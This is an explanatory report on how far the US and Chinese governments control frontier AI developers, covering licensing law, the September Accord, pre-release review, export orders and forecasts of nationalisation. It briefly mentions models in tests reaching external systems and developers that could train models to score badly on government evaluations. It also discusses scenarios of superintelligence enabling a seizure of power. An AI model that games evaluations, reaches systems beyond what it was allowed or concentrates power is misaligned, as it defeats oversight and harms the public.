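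Vagle's advice is sensible because Congress would have to write the law before any court settled the question. The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, and later cases on permits suggest what a careful licensing law would contain:

- published criteria that tell developers which models need a licence and when officials may refuse one
- a short deadline for a decision
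- a duty on the government to justify a refusal with evidence
- a quick ruling by a court, which could examine classified evidence in private.

The Ninth Circuit had objected to the lack of similar safeguards in the encryption rules. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not released its framework for AI models, which he considers a licensing system in practice, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. If publishing weights required a licence under unpublished criteria, a developer would have a strong argument that the system was unconstitutional.

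The First Amendment could also limit how the government uses the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could argue that it makes an expressive choice when it trains Claude to refuse certain requests, much as a newspaper does when it rejects an article. The government would reply that it was ordering a tool, not forcing Anthropic to express an opinion. That reply is persuasive for software that sorts satellite images, but less so for a model that discusses politics and ethics.

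### Ranking the powers

The table lists the powers from strongest to weakest legal basis. It also ranks them by how much control each would give the government, with 1 being the most. The ranks are judgements, and powers ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

| Legal strength | Power | Control | What the government would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classification of government-funded work | 6 | Control of its own versions of a model |
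| 2 | Patent secrecy order | 8 | A delay in publishing one invention |
| 3 | Demand for information under the Defense Production Act | 7 | Knowledge of training runs and tests |
| 4 | Priority order for an existing model or computing power | 4 | First call on what a company already sells |
| 5 | Emergency economic powers | 5 | Limits on foreign customers and investors |
| 6 | New law like the Atomic Energy Act | 1 | Power over weights, staff and training runs |
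| 7 | Order to retrain a model | 3 | A model that behaves as the military wants |
| 8 | Seizure without a statute | 2 | The company's weights and computers, but not its staff |

The new law ranks sixth for legal strength because it would include secrecy rules for private research. A law that only licensed large training runs would rank much higher, perhaps third, and would still give the government more control than most existing powers do. The main obstacle to such a law is political, since Congress would have to pass it.

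A president can also get results from a legally weak power. Truman's officials nominally ran the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court stopped them, and Anthropic obeyed the June export order for 18 days without any ruling on whether the order was lawful. Frontier models can lose their lead within months, so even if a company wins in court, competitors may have overtaken its model by then.

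## How much control over frontier AI do governments hold now?

As of December 2026, the US government controls frontier AI mainly through arrangements that companies have accepted and could formally leave. It has compelled companies only briefly, as with the June export order. China's government has more ways to compel its developers, though they also remain privately owned. Almost every other government relies on models that foreign companies own and run.

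### Ownership

The US government does not appear to hold a stake in any leading model developer, but officials have discussed taking one. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, and American households could receive part of the returns. White House officials had reportedly discussed this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year before President Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic points.

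The two plans would give the government very different amounts of control. A fund can pay dividends without holding voting rights. In May the Commerce Department agreed to grant about $2 billion to nine companies working on quantum computing in return for shares. One of them, the chip maker GlobalFoundries, reportedly planned to give the government a stake of only about 1%.

A 50% stake could let officials choose the board, but it would be expensive. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so half of OpenAI alone would be worth about $700 billion. Even a small stake would give the government a financial interest in the sales of products whose safety it also has to judge.

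The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning. That seems right, but wording in a draft bill does not give anyone the power to buy or seize a company.

### Research and the September Accord

No federal official decides which models American companies train or how much computing power they use. The government influences training mainly through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The White House has since listed xAI, Elon Musk's company, as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out much of the computing power that AI developers use, are not among the six companies.

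The title is misleading because the Accord covers existing AI as well as machines far smarter than people. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left the existing legal definitions unchanged.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

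- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached external systems.

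The Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although its text allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Attendees disagreed about what they had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", Basu reports, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

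A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the Accord. Trump announced on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day clock would run out in mid-February 2027 if it started in mid-October.

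The Federal Trade Commission enforces a law against deceptive business practices. The agency could therefore bring a case against a company that advertises an outside audit but never hires an auditor, even though no law requires the audit.

The September text set no deadlines. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

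The six companies can easily meet the letter of these commitments. Each hires its own auditor, the minimum standards are internal, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit against undemanding standards would reveal little. Still, outsiders can check whether the companies meet the other deadlines. In January, anyone will be able to ask the companies who their auditors are and what those auditors may inspect.

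### Release and the order of 2 June

Trump signed the June executive order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy that he feared could weaken America's technological lead (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials and using classified tests of cyber capability (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). A model that is unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might not qualify.

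Under the order, a participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports described them as a period before public release. If a company releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government would see it before the first outside customer did, possibly months before the public.

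Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permit system for new models. This gives developers only limited protection. It restricts only what officials can do under that part of the order, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not win a case by relying on section 3(c) alone.

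The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the arrangements behind it, including the NSA's classified tests and the review period. Once the voluntary review is working, Congress, or a president with the necessary legal authority, could make it mandatory much faster than either could build a mandatory review from nothing.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the review is, because the administration has kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies sent Trump a letter urging him to publish it (ARI, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress complained in August about an "ad-hoc" AI strategy, while the White House and the companies worked on secret safety measures. It is reasonable to keep the NSA's tests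 secret, because developers could otherwise train models to score badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. Those risks do not explain why the rules on deadlines, confidentiality and disagreements should also be secret.

### Who gets a new model first

In July the government appeared to take over from developers the decision about who could use certain frontier models. Anthropic had chosen the partners in Project Glasswing who could use Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government now had to approve both partner lists under a programme called Gold Eagle, although the White House described participation as voluntary. The account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, and they disagreed.

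The two sources' account is plausible because officials had already sought in June to limit Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The executive order provides only for joint selection, which leaves the developer a say, whereas an approval requirement gives officials a veto. If the sources are right, practice had gone beyond the order's text within seven weeks.

A bank with early access to a strong cyber model can find and fix flaws in its software before criminals have a comparable tool, while a rival that has to wait stays exposed for longer. Officials who approve the list of recipients therefore affect competition in industries outside AI. They may have good reasons to put hospitals and power companies first, but without published criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether it was turned down for security reasons or for lack of political connections.

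### Military and intelligence use

Trump set the rules for military and intelligence agencies in a separate memorandum on 5 June. According to the White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must adopt advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and must ensure that no outside party can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, which the White House blamed for dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

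Both instructions address complaints that officials had raised in the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already widened its choice of suppliers in May, when it announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks. The approval rule changes little for a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic already cannot alter after delivery. It matters more when the developer runs the model on its own computers and updates it often, because the developer might need permission even to install a safety fix.

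Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. This standard is broader than breach of contract. An agency that applied it to a company's public criticism would probably run into the First Amendment problem that Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. It would be much easier to defend if applied to repeated refusals to perform agreed work.

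Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to cabinet members and agency heads, so it binds them and not the companies. One law firm expects the agencies to turn it into contract requirements, which would bind their suppliers. A developer with no government business could largely ignore it, although intelligence officials may still get in touch. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have instructions to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. These relationships are partly meant to protect models and data centres from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026), and many developers would welcome that help.

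The White House promised that agencies would never use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights and civil liberties in words only. The promise also does not address Anthropic's objection to surveillance that existing law allows. The memorandum left rules on autonomous weapons to a Pentagon directive that has yet to be updated.

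### What binds and what is voluntary

The table compares the main federal measures by legal force. State laws are separate.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review under the June order | Agencies only | Nothing under the order, though officials have pointed to export controls |
| Government approval of early-access lists | Unclear, since the rules are secret | Unknown |
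| September Accord | Nobody in law | Bad publicity and pressure from the task force |
| June memorandum | Agencies, and suppliers through contracts | Loss of government business |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Agencies and their contractors | Exclusion from government work |
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | Fines or prosecution |

Developers consider these measures together. The review is legally voluntary, but that description has understated the pressure to take part since Jeffrey Kessler warned uncooperative companies in July. If a developer declined the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences, that would clearly show that the review is voluntary in practice. There does not seem to be a public example.

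None of the binding measures lets the government order a company to train a safer model or stop a training run. They restrict customers and contracts, so they mostly affect a model after the company has built it.

### How China steers its developers

China's government controls the release of models more directly, because developers must file and register them with regulators. It can also use cybersecurity reviews and data rules against a company. The Cairo Review describes less formal methods, including communication through Communist Party channels, partnerships with state-owned enterprises and "administrative guidance". Such guidance may not be based on a specific statute, but a company that needs licences, computing power and state customers has strong reasons to follow it.

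The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. ITAR is meant to control the spread of engineers' knowledge, but it requires a licence to share that knowledge and leaves engineers free to travel.

Military demand gives the Chinese state another form of influence. Reuters reported in October 2025 that procurement notices from the Chinese armed forces mentioned DeepSeek's models. Official policy calls for military AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable". The Cairo Review interprets this as giving the state final authority without requiring every developer to become a state company. A Chinese developer probably could not publicly refuse the military's terms and then sue, as Anthropic did.

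Even so, Beijing has reasons to limit its control. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese developers need elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. It warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind despite privileged access to computing power. The travel limits can work against these needs by reducing researchers' contact with foreign colleagues.

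On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. The June order in the United States did almost the reverse, mainly stopping remote use.

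The draft also exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so the exemption protects a large part of what they offer abroad. It gives them less certainty about unreleased models, whose weights are not yet public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

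### What allies lost in June

The order against Anthropic showed other governments how little say they had. Even in allied countries, businesses and government users lost Fable 5 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into two "producer states", the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others, to varying degrees.

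An agreement with a developer does not guarantee a foreign customer access to a model, because the US government can restrict it. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Eleven days later, the US Commerce Department required a licence for every foreigner who wanted to use the newer Mythos 5.

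Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model. But they expect the dependence to become more serious as models improve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that within 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Defenders will want models at least as good as the ones attackers can buy.

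### What "sovereign" AI can mean

A country that wanted complete independence would have to train its own frontier models, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider unrealistic for all but a handful of states. The United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would be 8 to 43 times as high after three years.

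Some analysts think states can realistically control how models run, what data they receive and who may use them. For example, a government could install an open-weight model in a domestic data centre, where no foreign official could switch it off. The government would still depend on imported chips and on someone else to train the next version.

It would also get a weaker model. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 recent browser flaws, the best closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on about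 20, while Kimi K3 never did.

The comparison probably exaggerates what a dependent state would give up by choosing an open-weight model. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. A ministry checking its own software might therefore find a smaller difference. But Kimi K3 comes from China, and American restrictions on Chinese open models could make it awkward for an ally to rely on one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the open-weight option is both more capable and more exposed to politics than people assume.

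They recommend combining it with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing, investment in skilled staff and better basic security. The guarantees would be the most valuable part if Washington agreed to them. They would have to come from the US government, because a developer's promise cannot bind it. A small country has little to offer in return, but a group of countries that buys a lot of American AI or supplies chipmaking equipment has more.

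At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation promoted "sovereign AI technologies" for allies and rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). How much control such a system gives a buyer depends on what the buyer receives. A country that holds the weights and owns the chips can keep the model running after a dispute with the US government, but one that buys remote access through an American company could be cut off, as users of Fable 5 were.

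### British and EU export rules

British and EU export lists do not single out frontier models. Both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, so they too usually leave general-purpose models uncontrolled.

Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, a company exports controlled software or technology by sending it electronically, or making it available online, to people outside the EU. Neither Britain nor the EU has a deemed export rule as broad as the American one. A company in London can normally let a foreign colleague study a controlled design in the office without an export licence, unless it has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction.

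These rules give Britain and the EU little influence over the most capable models, because American and Chinese companies train most of them. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it does much of its research in London. The British government could in principle restrict what that office sends abroad, but DeepMind's American parent company could move the work elsewhere.

### The United States and China compared

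The table rates each government's control over its own developers. The ratings are judgements from public information, which is scarcer for China.

| What the government might control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Very little: talks about stakes | Limited: mostly private firms, some with state partners |
| Direction of research | Little: voluntary safety teams and audits | Considerable: plans, computing power and guidance |
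| Who may use a model | Considerable: export letters and reported approval of early users | Considerable at home; draft export rules exempt remote use |
| Release | Moderate: voluntary review under pressure | Strong: compulsory filing and registration |
| Military use | Moderate: companies can refuse but lose the business | Strong: final authority rests with the state |

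## Is it inevitable that states take control of the most capable AI?

Although the US government still relies mostly on agreements and pressure, some writers think that states will sooner or later take over the most capable systems. Their argument combines four claims:

1. The most capable AI will give whoever controls it decisive military power.
2. States do not leave such power in private hands.
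3. States are able to take it from its private owners.
4. Rivalry between states removes the option of waiting.

If all four claims are true, a takeover follows, whatever officials say they want today. But an outcome is inevitable only if every step towards it is close to certain. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. At 95% each, it would be about 81%. These numbers are illustrative, and a state could also take over for other reasons. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a future in which fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI development. The US and a few partners, such as Britain, then hold a monopoly over computing power, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent.

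### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He also thought such a project was necessary, but he presented his main claim as a prediction.

He expected frightening demonstrations to come first, such as a model that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that superintelligence was near, and the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies might add to the alarm. The mood in Washington would change in 2026 or 2027. The companies would then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move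 to a secure site. He compared this change to the spring of 2020, when American politicians went from dismissing COVID-19 to spending more than 10% of national income on it within weeks.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the state. He did not think the government had to own the companies. He pointed out that private firms help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, so his project would give private firms an unusually large role for work on a weapon of mass destruction. The project would still fit the strong form of the inevitability claim if officials ran the development.

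His deadline has not passed. He was broadly right about the mood in Washington, since the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models prompted the government to act in 2026. But the companies have not merged, and there is no sign of a joint project. In some ways policy has moved in the opposite direction. In a June memorandum, President Trump told national security agencies to buy from several suppliers, and the Pentagon expelled a leading developer whose researchers a national project would have needed.

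### The call for a Manhattan-style programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence and acquire it. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating. This plan would mainly have made the government a very large customer of these companies, whereas the Army ran the original Manhattan Project.

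Congress does not appear to have created the programme, and the Defense Production Act, which authorises those priority ratings, is close to expiring.

### The government in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By 2027 the government is in a close partnership with the company and controls key decisions about training and deployment, according to Anderson-Samways and Delaney's summary in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the United States centralises its computing power, combines its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources and brings in outside researchers to help make the system safe.

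The authors estimated in 2026 that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the speed in their scenario. The government's role has developed more slowly. Officials deal with several competing developers and do not decide when they start or stop training runs. As with Aschenbrenner's forecast, 2027 has not yet arrived, so these differences are evidence against the scenario but do not refute it.

### Is the military advantage decisive?

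Frontier models are already useful to the military. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. But the Pentagon decided it could manage without Claude, which it would have been unlikely to do if Claude had given it a decisive advantage over other countries.

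The claim depends on future systems, especially ones that speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a very large one. If a developer with a six-month lead over its rivals builds a system that makes its research ten times faster, it can do what would previously have taken five years before they have a comparable system. The example covers only research that AI can speed up. Factories, power stations and drones would still take time to build, and a rival that stole the weights could quickly erase much of the lead.

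Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs because the same chips are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. He is right that AI is mostly a civilian technology, but a technology with many civilian uses can still decide wars. The Cairo Review warns that the comparison could be self-fulfilling. The more company leaders liken their products to weapons, the easier it is for officials to justify exceptional control.

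### Will states tolerate it in private hands?

Encryption and satellites stayed private, unlike nuclear weapons. To get a wider sample, Anderson-Samways and Delaney compiled a list of 35 American innovations and classified each as government-led or purely private. The government led 78% of megaprojects, 57% of dual-use technologies and 40% of general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of past AI developments.

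These percentages show who originally developed a technology, not how often the government took over a project that private companies had already started, which is what a takeover of frontier AI would involve. When the government did lead, it usually organised a consortium or hired a contractor. Even the higher percentages are therefore weak evidence that states take such technologies from their owners.

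In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers and did not try to take ownership of the company. Officials would find private control of superintelligence much harder to accept. Aschenbrenner compares it to a chief executive having a personal nuclear arsenal, and expects officials of any party to step in once they see it that way. He is probably right, if they recognize the danger early enough to act.

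### Could a government take over if it tried?

Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that a new Manhattan Project for AI was unrealistic. They said the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Some of the most important AI laboratories belong to companies such as Google, whose main businesses are closely tied to their models. Taking over these laboratories would damage those businesses and provoke enormous legal and political resistance. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produces faster progress.

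The two researchers expected soft nationalisation instead. They listed thirteen groups of measures that the government could combine and tighten as its security concerns grew, among them:

- permanent government liaisons inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants
- approval before a large training run
- government representatives on company boards
- bans on the use of a model by categories of foreigners.

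Total nationalisation would be a last resort. The government could usually get what it needed with less trouble, because it wants to control only certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

This forecast has done better than the others so far. As predicted, the government barred foreigners from two models in June 2026 and has arranged early access to new ones. It has not put officials on company boards or demanded approval for training runs. The forecast was also easier to get right, since it covered everything from reporting duties to a near-complete takeover and gave no dates or probabilities.

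The state's shortage of skilled staff and its slow procedures also make a takeover less likely. A government could buy a company's computers but could not make its researchers stay. Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that officials may not notice the decisive moment. A nuclear test is unmistakable, whereas a model that makes research ten times faster might look from outside like any other new version. If progress is very fast, a government that waits for proof may have too little time to act.

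Courts have been a weaker obstacle, since the June export order ended before any judge could rule on it. A lasting takeover would give judges more time to rule and would probably require an act of Congress.

Congress can act quickly when its members are alarmed. In July 2008 it passed a law that let a federal agency take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge private mortgage companies, and the agency did so that September. Aschenbrenner uses COVID-19 to make the same point. The obstacles that Cheng and Katzke describe are real, but their strength depends on how alarmed officials are. An attack that killed thousands of people could remove most of the political resistance, but the government would still lack the engineers it needs.

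### What open weights change

A government can take over a company but not the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The Cairo Review argues that American intervention could help Chinese open-weight models, because foreign customers would value a product that Washington cannot withdraw.

Aschenbrenner thinks people overrate open models. He expects leading computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and developers to keep their best methods secret, which would leave two or three companies at the frontier and open models about two years behind. Taking over those companies would achieve far more if open models were two years behind than if they were four to seven months behind, the gap that the UK's AI Security Institute measured in cyber capabilities.

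### Does rivalry force governments to act?

Aschenbrenner's most practical reason for expecting a government project is espionage. He doubts that a private company can protect its weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, because this would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres, which he thinks only the government can provide. His conclusion goes too far, because the government can help guard a data centre without deciding what the company trains in it. But security on this scale would give officials a great deal of influence, including over whom a company employs.

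Either the US or the Chinese government could also tighten its control of AI because it believes the other has already done so. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that the US government will not let a company's values limit national security, while American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised.

But rivalry is also a reason to leave companies alone, as both the US and Chinese governments have recognised. A government that takes over its country's AI developers could fall behind while it reorganises them. Nobody knows how long the reorganisation would take, so the fear of losing a race can support either taking over companies or leaving them alone.

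Governments could also agree to slow the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario from July 2026 by the AI 2027 team. In it, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control over AI as long as it is racing China, so the president proposes a joint system of regulation and China agrees. States end up with more control because they stop competing. The scenario is as much a proposal as a prediction, and it depends on what the essay calls a "hypothetical wise statesman president".

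### Could companies outweigh or capture the state?

The argument for inevitability assumes that the state stays stronger than the companies. Aschenbrenner thinks this might not last. If private companies built superintelligence, he writes, individual chief executives might be able to overthrow the US government. They would not need their employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their employees' work.

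In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, the superintelligence is loyal to a committee of senior OpenBrain staff and government officials, who together gain power over humanity's future. It would be hard to say whether the state or the company had captured the other. Officials would sit on the committee, but Congress, the courts and voters might have little influence.

Companies can also gain influence in less dramatic ways. Sam Altman lobbied for a public wealth fund that would hold government shares in OpenAI, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. A company may welcome the government as a shareholder because the government would then have a reason to protect the company's profits. The Cairo Review expects cloud providers to gain power too, because they host the models and can warn officials about a competitor's product, as Amazon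 reportedly did with Fable 5.

No AI company today is close to being more powerful than the US government. Anthropic switched off its two best models within hours of receiving a letter. Developers also depend on the state for permits, electricity connections and protection from spies. A company would have to greatly reduce that dependence, probably with systems far more capable than today's, before it could openly defy the government.

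### What forecasters expect

The most careful forecast comes from a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked them to suppose that a system able to speed up AI research tenfold is "first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035", and to estimate the probability that it "is built and acquired via a [US government]-led project". A project counts only if the government decides when to start and stop training and acquires the finished model, so strict regulation alone would not qualify.

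The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. The participants were very unsure. Their 90% ranges ran from 11% to 61% on average, and three hours of discussion barely changed their minds. They also divided the 34% among five routes.

| Route | What the government would do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coordinate several laboratories in one project | 14% |
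| Private contractor | Hire one willing company | 9% |
| Government laboratory | Build the system itself from the start | 4% |
| Nationalisation | Move a company's unfinished project into a government laboratory | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | Force one company to build the system | 3% |

Participants gave nationalisation and compulsion a combined chance of only 7%. The full chance of a forced project is somewhat higher, because a consortium could also involve some coercion. Still, participants put most of their probability on projects that companies might join willingly. They gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if one happened.

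Online platforms have posed similar questions with less precise definitions. In late 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of a US AI company or project by a 2029 deadline (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). An older Metaculus question, which asks whether the first artificial general intelligence will come from a nationalised organisation, stood at 12% with 69 forecasters.

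Traders on Kalshi, where people bet real money, were less sceptical. The market resolves to "yes" only if the government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. The price implied a 37% chance in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). The later deadline explains little of the difference from Metaculus, because at a constant yearly risk, one more year would raise 20% to only about 26%. Traders may have read "control" more broadly or disagreed with the Metaculus forecasters about the odds.

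The market was also very thin. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts and found that the price fell nine points in April, then recovered two days later, for no apparent reason. Such odds can also move quickly on political news. Prediction Hunt reported that in another market, the odds of a government stake in OpenAI jumped from 18% to 64% in three days in June.

Forecasters give softer forms of control higher probabilities. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" for at least one frontier company, but only three people had answered. A related question showed a 36% chance that the government would require security clearances for research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028.

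In a larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order would not have counted as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

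### The strong form: states will own AI or run its development

The evidence does not support the claim that states will inevitably take control of the most capable AI. A government-led project is a serious possibility, and 34% is a reasonable starting estimate of its probability in the United States. That estimate could rise quickly after an attack or a major theft of model weights. But the government would need to recognise the danger early, persuade Congress and keep the researchers, and it could fail at any of these.

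The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards direct control:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a major training run that the government learns about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

These events can also be used to test the strong form. Mythos was an early case of the first of them, and the government responded with tests, access lists and a temporary export order while Anthropic stayed private. This is only modest evidence against the strong form, because its proponents can say that Mythos was not dangerous enough to prompt a takeover.

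China might also take direct control if a developer became indispensable while resisting the state's guidance, if a model caused a major safety or political incident, or if war over Taiwan became imminent. The Cairo Review adds two causes: an American breakthrough that made Beijing distrust its private developers, and loss of control over the computing power they use. It expects tighter licensing and direct instructions before any formal seizure, so outsiders might find it hard to tell when China had gone from guiding a company to running it.

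### The weak form: states will get their way in disputes

The weak form fits events in the United States much better, but not perfectly. The government got its way over access to Fable 5 but not over Anthropic's limits on military use. It is most likely to prevail when officials believe the danger is urgent and the company has no quick remedy in court. The weak form is false for most other countries, because they have little authority over the developers.

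A claim that state control is inevitable needs a deadline, because otherwise its supporters can always say it will happen later. Aschenbrenner's forecast will have failed if there is no government project by the end of 2028. The table lists other events that should change people's minds.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
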